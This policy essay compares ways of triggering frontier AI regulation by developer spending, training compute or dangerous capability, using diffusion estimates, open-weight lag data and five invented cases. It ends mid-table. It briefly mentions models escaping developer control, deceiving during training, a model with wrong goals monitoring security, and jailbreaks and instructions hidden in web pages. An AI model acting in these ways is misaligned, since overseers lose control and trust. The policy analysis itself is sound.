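# Regulating leading AI developers or regulating dangerous capabilities wherever they appear

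## What can bring an AI developer or model under a rule

Over the past few years, governments have begun to write laws for the most capable artificial intelligence models. The laws are meant to address severe harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or slipping out of its developer's control. Lawmakers have to decide early on what such a law covers. It can apply to the few companies that spend enough to build the leading models, or to any model that has a dangerous ability, no matter who built it or how little it cost.

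Leading developers and developers of models with dangerous capabilities are largely the same firms at first, but less so over time, because leading models become more expensive to train while existing capabilities become cheaper to reproduce. The cost of training a leading model grows about 3.5 times each year, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls. New capabilities therefore tend to appear first at the few firms that can afford them and later become affordable to many others, as Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). A rule that applies only to those few firms will eventually miss a dangerous model that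 someone else has built cheaply. If the rule instead applies to anyone whose model has a listed dangerous capability, it will cover more people every year, and it won't reach a leading firm whose next model has a dangerous capability that nobody has thought to list.

### How developers make models and release them

A model is a very long list of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than a hundred independent experts, explains them as the strengths of the connections between simple processing units stacked in layers. During training, the developer feeds the model a huge quantity of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. Nobody programs the resulting skills individually, so developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. *Domestic frontier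 AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives this as the reason governments rely on indirect measures of danger.

The usual indirect measure is training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic step. (An almost identical abbreviation stands for operations per second, which measures a chip's speed, and some laws and papers mix the two up.) Totals are written as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is a thousand times 10^23. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 model as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP.

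That figure covers only part of a developer's computation. Developers also run failed experiments and train smaller trial models, and final training runs account for a minority of research compute spending, according to a March 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Many recent models also perform better when they use more computation to answer a question, which doesn't count as training.

A developer that has trained a model can keep the weights on its own servers or publish them. If it keeps them, it can use the model only in-house or sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers' software send requests to the model and receive answers. Publishing them makes the model open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter it. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security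 Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous skills, publication gives users privacy and a model that no provider can change while they are using it. But the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor for misuse across all copies, ban a user or withdraw the model.

Two further techniques let people build on someone else's training. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a narrow set of examples and at a small fraction of the original cost. It can add a skill, but it can also remove a model's tendency to decline harmful requests, which AISI notes is often easy for anyone who holds the weights. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It does not require the stronger model's weights, since answers collected through an API are enough. In both cases, another developer did much of the computation behind a skill, which complicates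 any rule that counts computation.

The supply chain also includes deployers, people or firms that use a model they did not build, such as a hospital that buys an AI note-taking service.

### The trigger and the duty

Debates about AI law often conflate the trigger, which is the fact that brings a developer, model or user under a rule, with the duty, which is what the rule then requires. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) separate the two and argue mainly about the trigger. They offer sample language for a statute that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The duty could still be light or heavy. A covered company might have to disclose its riskiest activities and the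 tests it has run, or it might face something like the regime for nuclear power plants, with operating licences and continuous inspection.

A law's trigger and the duty it imposes can concern different kinds of things. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a possible statute that would apply to any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP, but would regulate the company as a whole, including its defences against sabotage by its own staff. Conversely, a law triggered by a company's spending can require the company to publish, for every model it offers to the public, a current document on how the model should behave. An objection to the trigger therefore may not apply to the duty. The law's burden depends on both how many people it covers and what each of them has to do.

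Most triggers in this field are thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested after he vetoed a frontier AI bill, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity. American law has many thresholds. Banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision from the Federal Reserve, and businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from some record-keeping under labour law. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a threshold draws a line even though most risks vary continuously, and that a measurable quantity may track the risk only loosely.

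### Three triggers and the use rule

A developer trigger depends on the firm's revenue, head count or research spending. Much of the literature calls this entity-based regulation. A compute trigger depends on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and a since-rescinded American executive order set it at 10^26. A capability trigger depends on evidence, such as a high score on a test of finding security holes in software, that a model can do a specified dangerous thing.

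A use rule applies to what someone does with an AI system, whoever built it, so it falls on deployers as well as developers. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required companies above small-business size to write impact assessments when they used AI in decisions that materially affect a person's access to things like loans, insurance or jobs. A Hoover Institution paper treats regulating how AI is applied as a separate task from regulating the development of ever more capable systems, and as the more feasible of the two.

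Authors classify triggers in different ways. Ball and Ramakrishnan group compute and capability triggers as "model-based", since both describe a model. Bommasani and colleagues place compute under cost and have four kinds of threshold in total.

| Kind of threshold in the California Report | Example | Earliest point at which anyone can know it | Closest term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer properties | Number of employees, revenue | Before training | Developer trigger |
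| Cost properties | Training compute, or the price of that compute | Before training, as an estimate | Compute trigger |
| Model properties | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | After the developer has built the model | Capability trigger |
| Impact properties | Number of commercial users | After release | None exactly; a use rule comes nearest |

The match is rough in two places. A company's total annual research spending belongs in the first row, even though it is a sum of money, because the cost row covers the cost of building one model. A use rule also need not count users, since it can apply to a single lender with a single scoring tool. But Bommasani and colleagues mention the type of use under impact, with hiring and housing among their examples, so the two ideas overlap.

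The third column matters because a developer that finds out only after release that it has crossed a line cannot go back and handle its training data differently. But a quantity that is known early can be harder to verify. Outsiders can rerun a capability test to check the developer's result, whereas checking a compute figure may require someone to monitor the data centre. No row of the table does well on every count, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing the quantity that fits the rule's purpose.

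Part of the disagreement over purpose comes from the word "frontier", which has two meanings in use, according to Toner and Fist's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, a summary of expert workshops held in 2023. The first is the most capable models existing at a given date and, by extension, the firms that build them. The second is everything above a fixed level of risk, which over time comes to include models far behind the best. Toner and Fist prefer the first meaning for regulation but concede that governments probably have to manage both. A high spending trigger tends to follow the first meaning, and a capability trigger the second. A fixed compute threshold starts close to the first but moves away from it as ordinary training runs grow past the threshold.

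### Five test cases

The following cases are invented, but each resembles something that exists or easily could. They differ in money, compute and release method, so a rule that works well for one may work badly for another.

Case A is a firm with $20 billion in revenue that sells API access to a model it trained with 5×10^26 FLOP. It is the kind of company most people picture when they call for a frontier AI law, and its model used as much training compute as the largest run on Epoch AI's list. Once a law covers A, the difficulty is specifying what it applies to. Such a firm constantly revises its models, builds them into other software, and sells smaller versions alongside the large one. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024, which outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding although it almost certainly fell below the compute threshold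 in California's vetoed bill. Lawmakers also have to decide how much responsibility A has for preventing its customers from misusing the API, for example to attack a hospital network.

Case B is a lab with no revenue that spends $2 billion a year and uses a model trained with 2×10^26 FLOP only internally. It sells nothing, so there are no customers to complain and no release date to trigger a duty to test. Yet the model may be writing the lab's code or trading on its behalf, and some of the risk comes from the lab's other systems and its security, which outsiders cannot inspect. B's spending is large by ordinary standards but small next to that of Anthropic, a leading developer, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. And because final training runs take up a minority of research compute spending,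 a lab's budget can be a poor guide to the size of its largest model.

Case C is a foreign firm with $200 million in revenue. It publishes the weights of a model that was trained with 4×10^25 FLOP and is as capable at cyber tasks as the leading models were last year. The training compute falls between the two best-known thresholds, at four times the European one and less than half the American one. The firm is small for the industry and may have no office in the country that wants to regulate it, and it cannot recall the weights once they are published.

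Real models come close to this. AISI found in 2026 that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had cyber skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The American government's testing body, CAISI, judged it probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but still well short of the best closed American models. For its successor, GLM-5.3, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months. So C, which is a year behind, is if anything a milder case than the real ones. Such cases are hard to judge because whether last year's frontier capabilities are dangerous this year depends on what defenders have done since.

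Case D is a two-person startup that fine-tunes C's model for cyber work and sells it as an app. The fine-tuning took 10^22 FLOP, one four-thousandth of the compute that C used. If only D's own compute counts, D is far below the European line. If C's training counts too, D's model is above the line, and so is any copy of C's model that a hobbyist downloads and adjusts. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that anyone can write a good general definition of a new model, because a strict one would require new paperwork for every minor change and a loose one could miss an important change. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may want different obligations for the original developer and for someone who modifies the model. Another complication is that D's product is good at finding security holes, which helps both the people who patch them and the people who exploit them.

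Case E is a university group that publishes a biology-only design model trained with 10^23 FLOP. That is a five-thousandth of A's compute, and the model would be useless for general tasks such as writing an email. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly on general tests. A tool for designing biological molecules is an obvious candidate. Toner and Fist left such narrow models as an open question, giving the protein-folding model AlphaFold as their example. Sources also disagree on whether such models are narrow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2, another biology model, as general-purpose AI because scientists can adapt them to many tasks in biology. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers models intended for a wide range of intellectual tasks and for reasoning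 comparable to a person's, which would probably exclude E's model.

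## How a capability spreads from a few firms to many

A rule that covers only the largest developers can be enough for longer if training gets cheaper slowly and if it is hard to avoid training costs by copying an existing model. Pilz and colleagues used a short mathematical analysis to work out the effects of cheaper training, then treated copying as one of several complications.

### The access effect and the performance effect

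They divide the path from money to results into two steps. A developer invests i dollars in training. Hardware price performance, f_h, turns those dollars into computation, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, turns the computation into performance, p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something a developer can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word of a text. A capability is what performance makes possible, such as writing working software. Performance improves gradually as spending rises, but a capability may appear suddenly once performance passes a certain level.

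Over time, chip makers sell more computation per dollar and researchers find methods that need less of it. A fixed budget therefore buys higher performance each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. This also means that a fixed level of performance costs less each year, which is the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

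Suppose a large lab, a mid-sized company and a hobbyist each spend a constant amount, and capability X appears at some fixed level of performance. On any given date the lab's budget buys the most performance, so the lab reaches X first, followed by the company and then the hobbyist. The lab keeps its lead as X spreads because its own performance also keeps rising, and by the time the hobbyist has X, the lab may have found a more dangerous capability, Y.

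This relies on some assumptions that Pilz and colleagues later relax. Budgets have not stayed constant, since AI companies' spending on compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest firms. Leading developers also increasingly keep their better algorithms secret, so others get them later. Both trends lengthen the lead, but a performance ceiling shortens it. For example, programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, after which a bigger budget brought almost no useful improvement, while everyone else could still catch up.

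Narrow models can also reach a capability before the large labs do. Pilz and colleagues note that an early version of AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its GPT-3 language model in the same year. The university group in case E might therefore be the first to reach some dangerous biological capability, so no large lab would have given warning.

### How fast the cost falls

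Suppose the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls by a factor g each year. After t years, a capability that cost C dollars costs C/g^t. The cost then falls from $100 million, roughly the reported cost of training GPT-4, to $1 million in ln(100)/ln(g) years. This takes about 4.2 years if g is 3, 2.6 years if g is 6, and 1.7 years if g is 16. Because of the logarithm, an error in g changes the result much more when g is small. Raising g from 16 to 60 shortens the time by only about half a year, while lowering it from 3 to 1.5 adds about seven years.

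The eight-month halving time given earlier corresponds to a g of about 2.8. Some other estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay that gives its author's own views, collects several estimates. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given result fell about threefold a year, and their 2025 analysis found sixfold. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found threefold, also in 2025. The essay's own figure is tenfold, offered as a loose guess.

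The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The paper puts the yearly fall at 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how one averages the data. After weighing other evidence, its author expects about 20-fold.

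| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Uncertainty interval | Years from $100 million to $1 million | Years across the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) | 4.2 | 1.1 to 11.4 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) | 4.2 | 1.2 to 6.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%) | 2.6 | 1.2 to 6.6 |
| Epoch AI essay, best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) | 2.0 | 1.2 to 6.6 |
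| MIRI, overall expectation | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) | 1.5 | 0.9 to 6.6 |

The two right-hand columns apply the formula above and assume that the price of computation stays constant, but chips also improve. Pilz and colleagues estimate that hardware price performance doubles about every two years, which multiplies g by roughly 1.4. Under Epoch AI's tenfold guess for g, that shortens the wait from 2.0 years to about 1.7.

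Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Ho and colleagues (2024) looked only at pre-training, the initial stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text, and their data ended in 2023. MIRI's analysis includes later stages of training, covers 2023 to 2025, and is explicitly about catching up, meaning how cheaply someone can reproduce a result that another developer has already achieved. That measure is more relevant to a regulator worried about proliferation, but less useful for predicting how fast the leading developers will improve.

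MIRI's analysis uses several score levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level, the author picked out the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and drew a line through them. The slopes range from about twofold a year at one level to about 30,000-fold at another. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* suspected that the result was due to two models whose developers had used compute wastefully, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When the author reran the analysis without them, the higher average dropped from about 60 to 44, the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the claim.

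Two other objections still stand. Developers may tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. The figures also leave out the part of the cost that has moved from training to answering questions. But the commenter agreed that threefold was too low for catching up, and forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year at one score level. The two therefore disagreed less than their argument suggests. A yearly fall of 10- to 20-fold seems a reasonable central guess, though 5-fold or 50-fold would not be surprising.

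The value of g may also differ between developers. Epoch AI's essay describes experiments in which a transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in runs of 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times less in runs of 3×10^16. If most improvements help large runs more than small ones, the access effect is weaker for a hobbyist than for a big company. But those experiments were tiny, and the paper behind them extrapolates across five orders of magnitude to the scale of real models.

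### Copying instead of training

All of this concerns people who train their own models. The startup in Case D instead downloads C's weights and fine-tunes them right away. To match C's model by training from scratch with one four-thousandth of C's compute, it would have to wait about 3.6 years at a g of 10, or 7.5 years at a g of 3. Spies or criminals who steal a closed model's weights also avoid the wait.

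Distillation falls between downloading a model and training one from scratch. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute. Distillation helps followers catch up, but as Epoch AI's essay points out, it doesn't give them capabilities beyond those of existing models. Large investors should therefore still reach new capabilities first.

Distillation also accounts for some of the high estimates of g, because researchers usually count the compute used to train the smaller model but not the compute used to train the stronger one. MIRI's 20-fold figure already includes some of this effect, so adding a further speed-up for distillation would count part of it twice.

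In January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. It scored about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, as xAI's Grok 4 had six and a half months earlier, and Epoch AI estimates that it used about one eighty-sixth of the training compute. Grok 4 may be an unusually inefficient model to compare against, and Epoch AI labels its compute figure speculative. Still, a regulator relying on the cost formula alone would have expected a reduction that large to take more than a year, even at a g of 20.

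### How far open-weight models lag

The gap between open-weight and closed models measures lead time more directly. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest index score up to then and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The same calculation for January 2023 to October 2025 had given three months.

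"Not significantly better" is a generous standard, because Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark scores. Requiring a higher score outright would lengthen the lag to six months. Epoch AI also suspects that the true gap is larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and suggests that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

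AISI's July 2026 estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated computer networks. In one 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model that was nearly seven months older. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and the networks had no active defenders. But it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

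The lag had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured through most of 2025. But AISI warned that nobody can infer anything about other capabilities from these tests, and the lag differs between skills. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. A regulator can't use a four-month lag in general ability, or in hacking, to predict when an open-weight model will be able to help with a biological weapon. AISI also said that its results don't predict whether open-weight developers will match the large jumps in cyber skill that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

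Later figures are mixed. In August, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but was still far behind the leading American models. The lag of six to seven months already mentioned for GLM-5.3 comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which used a cyber version of Epoch AI's index. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months, as the United States restricts their developers' access to rented chips and American firms get better at blocking distillation.

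On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gave a much shorter figure, putting Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware had just reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on a general index, compared with 65 for the best closed model. Both can be right, because a model may be far behind in points but only three months behind in time if the leaders have recently made a large jump. Taken together, the figures support a lag of three to nine months, but the methods behind them differ too much to show a trend.

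### How long oversight of the largest developers is enough

Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing large compute investors helps address the most severe risks "at least for a time", if those risks come from the most capable models and their large-scale use. The estimates above give a rough idea of how long. It will probably take years before someone with $1 million can train a model that recently cost $100 million. But another well-funded developer may match that model and publish the weights within months, and others could then use it without training their own.

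The measured lags start from a closed model's release, so a lab like B, which uses its model only internally, may have had the capability for some time before then. A government can use that extra time only if someone tells it about the capability. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to require large developers to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find, so that others have time to prepare.

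If the lead were four months, a regulator that took three months to assess a new model would have one month left to act on the result. A law that bound only A and B could still be useful during that month. It would not apply to C once C had published a model with the same capability, or to D when D began selling an app built on that model.

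## The case for regulating the largest developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous models may one day come from firms well behind the leaders, but they still want a frontier AI law to start with the leaders. They think nobody yet knows how large the new risks are or when they will arrive, so the law's main purpose for now is to help the government and the public find out. They would therefore place its duties on the firms where unfamiliar capabilities are likely to appear first. They exclude narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims or recognise faces, and give rules based on models or on uses a smaller role alongside their proposal.

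### Risks that belong to the organisation

Some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own powerful models. It might fail to vet a new employee, who then sabotages the systems that control its models. Or it might quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent such things. A law that dealt only with how the developer tests and releases models would miss all of these risks.

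Models can also be dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer whose best model can carry out long tasks by itself but lacks non-public knowledge about making biological weapons, while a much weaker model in the same company has some of that knowledge. Each might look acceptable when tested alone. Hundreds of small models working in parallel could also be as dangerous as one large model, even though none took much compute to train. And if a developer lets a model with the wrong goals train its successors or monitor the company's security, the fault can spread to everything else the company builds.

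Others have since taken up this part of the argument. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors assess risks across the whole organisation. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposes that developers protect their algorithmic secrets, defend against insiders, and report on any substantially riskier models they use only internally. In *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ball himself expects the most important decisions about internal use, including using AI to improve AI, to come increasingly before any public release. Rules triggered by a release would take effect too late to govern those decisions.

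But all this supports a broad duty more than a developer trigger. The hybrid statute mentioned earlier would also cover these risks, because it regulates the whole company once it has trained one very large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this approach a sensible intermediate step. Organisational risk requires a developer trigger only when a firm's models all fall below the model-based line but are dangerous together. Any further case for a developer trigger has to rest on the practical advantages of counting firms and their spending.

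### Banks and drugs

The paper's main precedent is financial regulation. American law bases many requirements for financial institutions on characteristics of the institution, such as its size, whereas drug regulation starts from the individual product. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute this difference to how the two industries work. Financial products change quickly and vary a lot between firms, while drug development is slow and changes little from year to year. A failure in a bank's procedures can also make a safe product risky overnight, but a manufacturer usually can't make a drug riskier after shipping it.

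They think the developer of a widely used AI service has to keep monitoring it for as long as it runs, because attackers keep finding new prompts that bypass a model's restrictions and new ways to hide instructions in web pages that an AI agent will read. Passing a test on release day is weak evidence that the service will still be safe six months later.

The comparison suits the API seller in case A much better than the open-weight developer in case C. Once C has published its weights, other people run the copies, and better procedures at C will not make those copies safer. C's model is closer to the shipped drug, except that anyone with a copy can modify it. Even in finance, Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, consumer protection laws work alongside the rules for institutions.

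### A short list of firms and a figure in their accounts

The sample trigger is based on a firm's actual or planned yearly spending on "covered research," the draft's term for work on broadly capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer the $1 billion figure only as an illustration. Legislators could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or require a firm to exceed two thresholds at once.

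In 2025 the authors counted five to ten American firms at the frontier. An agency with a few dozen good staff could get to know that many companies well, and the authors think government has too little technical expertise to spread it over hundreds of firms. They also expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the techniques those companies use, and legislators without technical training can follow changes to the list more easily. A rule that applies to the leading companies should therefore need fewer updates than a compute threshold, which the authors expect to become outdated.

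The record since then supports this only in part. In July 2025 Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested two possible thresholds, annual revenue of about $100 million or research or capital spending of about $1 billion. By June 2026 Anthropic had raised the revenue threshold fivefold to $500 million, kept the research threshold at $1 billion, and added a condition that the firm develop models using more than 10^25 FLOP. Even the unchanged research threshold may not identify frontier developers for long. A lab that spends $300 million this year will pass $1 billion next year if its budget grows 3.5-fold, as the cost of training a leading model does. Without regular updates, the threshold will gradually cover firms that are nowhere near the frontier. In its framework, Anthropic calls for a review at least once a year.

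The list could also grow because the technology changes. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) attributes the industry's concentration to pre-training at huge scale, which requires scarce chips and energy that regulators can track. If progress comes to depend less on pre-training, the important firms may be more numerous and harder to identify.

Research spending has the advantage that organisations already track it for budgets and tax. For this reason, *Measuring AI R&amp;D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how far AI has taken over AI research, rates collecting such data as highly feasible. Standard tax definitions could help regulators compare companies. Regulators have no comparable records to show whether a model can help build a weapon.

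Even if a total is accurate, people can disagree about what it should include. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could hide much of their work from oversight if the rules counted only a complete training run and left out discarded branches. The sample statute also doesn't specify whether a firm that buys chips to use for four years has spent the whole price in the first year, or how to count computing that an investor provides in exchange for shares. These details could determine whether the statute covers a company that spends $900 million or $1.1 billion, though they make no difference for one that spends $10 billion.

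A company might also divide its research among several subsidiaries, each of which spends less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already deal with this problem. Courts sometimes disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, labour law can treat linked businesses as one employer, and banking regulation has tests for common control. They add that so few companies can claim to be at the frontier that trying to hide one would be obvious. This argument is persuasive for well-known American labs. But their sample definition refers only to "an individual or entity", so a real statute would need to add wording that combines the spending of related companies.

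### Spending as a sign of danger

A big budget is weak evidence of a dangerous model. One firm can waste $1 billion while another gets similar results cheaply, as Moonshot apparently did with Kimi K2.5. A spending trigger will treat identical models differently if one comes from a large firm and the other from a small one. The Center for Data Innovation objects to definitions of frontier AI that do this, arguing that they burden developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk and leave out systems that might. It wants the definition to follow capabilities as they advance. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) accepts training compute as a workable proxy but also calls for dynamic definitions focused on capabilities.

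Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the law routinely uses proxies, and that their trigger only has to cover the places where unfamiliar dangers are likely to appear first, not measure how dangerous each model is. They also doubt that a law meant to gather evidence should apply only after danger is proven, and they worry that requiring such proof would discourage firms from looking for it.

How well it works to regulate only the largest developers depends on what the law requires of them. If they mainly have to test and disclose, covering a harmless firm that spends heavily burdens it little, and missing a small firm for a while may be tolerable. If they have to prevent misuse instead, a missed firm could be the one whose models are misused.

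### Entrenchment and capture

People often object that AI regulation protects incumbents, because large companies can afford lawyers and small ones can't. Setting a high spending threshold largely avoids this problem, since small companies have no obligations under it. Ball and Ramakrishnan list reduced pressure towards market concentration as one of its benefits.

A $1 billion threshold for research spending still creates a problem for growing firms. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that would equal 2% of the research budget of a challenger that has just passed the threshold, but only 0.05% for a leader that spends $40 billion. The challenger would also take on every duty in the same year. Lawmakers could phase in the duties, though the sample text does not do so.

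Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees, is harder to fix. When a law covers fewer than ten firms, those firms employ most of the people who understand the subject, and staff move back and forth between the firms and government. Ball, for example, co-wrote the Carnegie paper, then worked in the White House, where he drafted much of its AI Action Plan, and in 2026 announced that he would lead a policy team at OpenAI. The Cognitive Revolution reports that he remains free to publish his own views. His move doesn't make the argument wrong, and Anthropic has endorsed a version of the trigger that would bind Anthropic itself. But a good deal of the thinking about how to regulate this small group of people and companies comes from the group itself.

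Ball later argued, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), that an American executive order on supposedly voluntary model testing had in practice become a licensing regime. He wants the government to regulate labs instead of individual models. According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, each lab would publish a safety framework under his plan, and private auditors certified by the government would check the lab against it. Paul Roetzer, SmarterX's founder, asked who would audit labs instead of working in them. He guessed that the United States has at most about 500 top-tier AI researchers, and said that none of them are leaving labs for government jobs.

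Readers who commented on the essay in Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, raised a different problem. A lab that writes the standard for its own audit can write one that is easy to pass. One of them noted that Ball concedes the circularity and expects the standards to converge with experience. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, might do better. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026) that supports the bill, licensed outside experts would evaluate whether a company's framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, which is a harder test than whether the company followed the framework. Anthropic suggests further protections against friendly auditors, such as government ratings, random assignment, a common industry fund to pay for the work, and waiting periods before an evaluator can join a developer.

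These measures would help with the auditors, but the regulator would still depend on a few firms for information. It would depend on them because the industry is concentrated, so a capability trigger would not remove that dependence either, as long as the same labs know most about their own models. The trigger would at least give the regulator a wider range of firms to deal with.

### Developers in other countries

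A Hoover Institution paper describes frontier development as spread across hundreds of institutions in dozens of nations, using published knowledge and commercially available compute. It concludes that no single jurisdiction can limit which capabilities exist. The figure of hundreds differs from a count of five to ten firms because the two measure different things. Hundreds of institutions may do advanced research while only a few can afford to build the largest models.

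*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, similarly argues that if only American labs slowed down, Chinese models would catch up and pose the risk instead. This is a weaker objection to a light duty to test and disclose, which need not slow anyone much. The government would also learn from the disclosures what foreign models may soon be able to do. A country can also set conditions for selling in its market, but a firm that posts its weights online may not need to sell there. Rules triggered by compute or capability face the same difficulty, so it is more an objection to national rules in general than to regulating the largest developers.

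### Dangerous models behind the frontier

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry less about evasion than about the objection that dangerous capabilities might spread so widely that models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons or cause comparable harm. They concede that a developer trigger may then be inadequate, but maintain that it would remain necessary because the most capable models would still pose risks of their own, such as sophisticated deception during training, or more severe versions of risks that already exist elsewhere.

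They write that they do not have "any very good answer" for dangerous capabilities behind the frontier. They suggest that a separate law could cover second-tier firms with such a capability if the number of firms were manageable, but doubt that it would stay manageable for long. Strict limits on possessing and using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. The measure they endorse with some confidence is a large investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. In a note, they also allow that it might be reasonable to regulate any developer whose model clearly shows a highly dangerous capability, provided lawmakers draft the rule cautiously.

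This is a large concession, and the rates of diffusion described earlier make it more pressing than the paper's tone suggests. If the compute needed for a given result falls tenfold each year, a result that costs $1 billion today would cost about $10 million in two years, even if nobody copies weights. Anthropic admits a similar limitation in its own trigger, writing that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense if dangerous models come to need less compute.

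The disagreement then depends mostly on how much harm last year's models can still do. If defenders have caught up with those models, the largest developers are responsible for most of the new risk, and a rule that covers only them addresses most of what matters. If defenders haven't caught up, the rule misses people who can already cause serious harm. The answer may well differ between hacking and biology, so the same rule could be adequate for one and inadequate for the other.

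The trigger also leaves a gap among the customers of the firms it covers. An article in Fast Company Middle East by a researcher who co-wrote a study in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* describes a game-theoretic model with a general-purpose developer and a company that adapts its AI for a particular market. Each chooses how much to invest in safety and performance, and a regulator can set a minimum for either or both. A safety rule for one company can change what the other does, so that the final product is no safer even though the regulated company has increased its efforts. The model is stylised and does not show how often this happens, but it is a reason not to assume that duties on a firm like A will make the apps built on its AI model safer.

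### The five cases under a $1 billion trigger

The table applies the sample trigger and Anthropic's stricter combination to the five cases. Anthropic's combination requires a model above 10^25 FLOP and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

| Case | $1 billion research trigger | Anthropic's 2026 combination |
|---|---|---|
| A, large API seller | Almost certainly covered | Covered |
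| B, internal-only lab | Covered if more than half of its spending is covered research | Covered on the same condition |
| C, foreign open-weight firm | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
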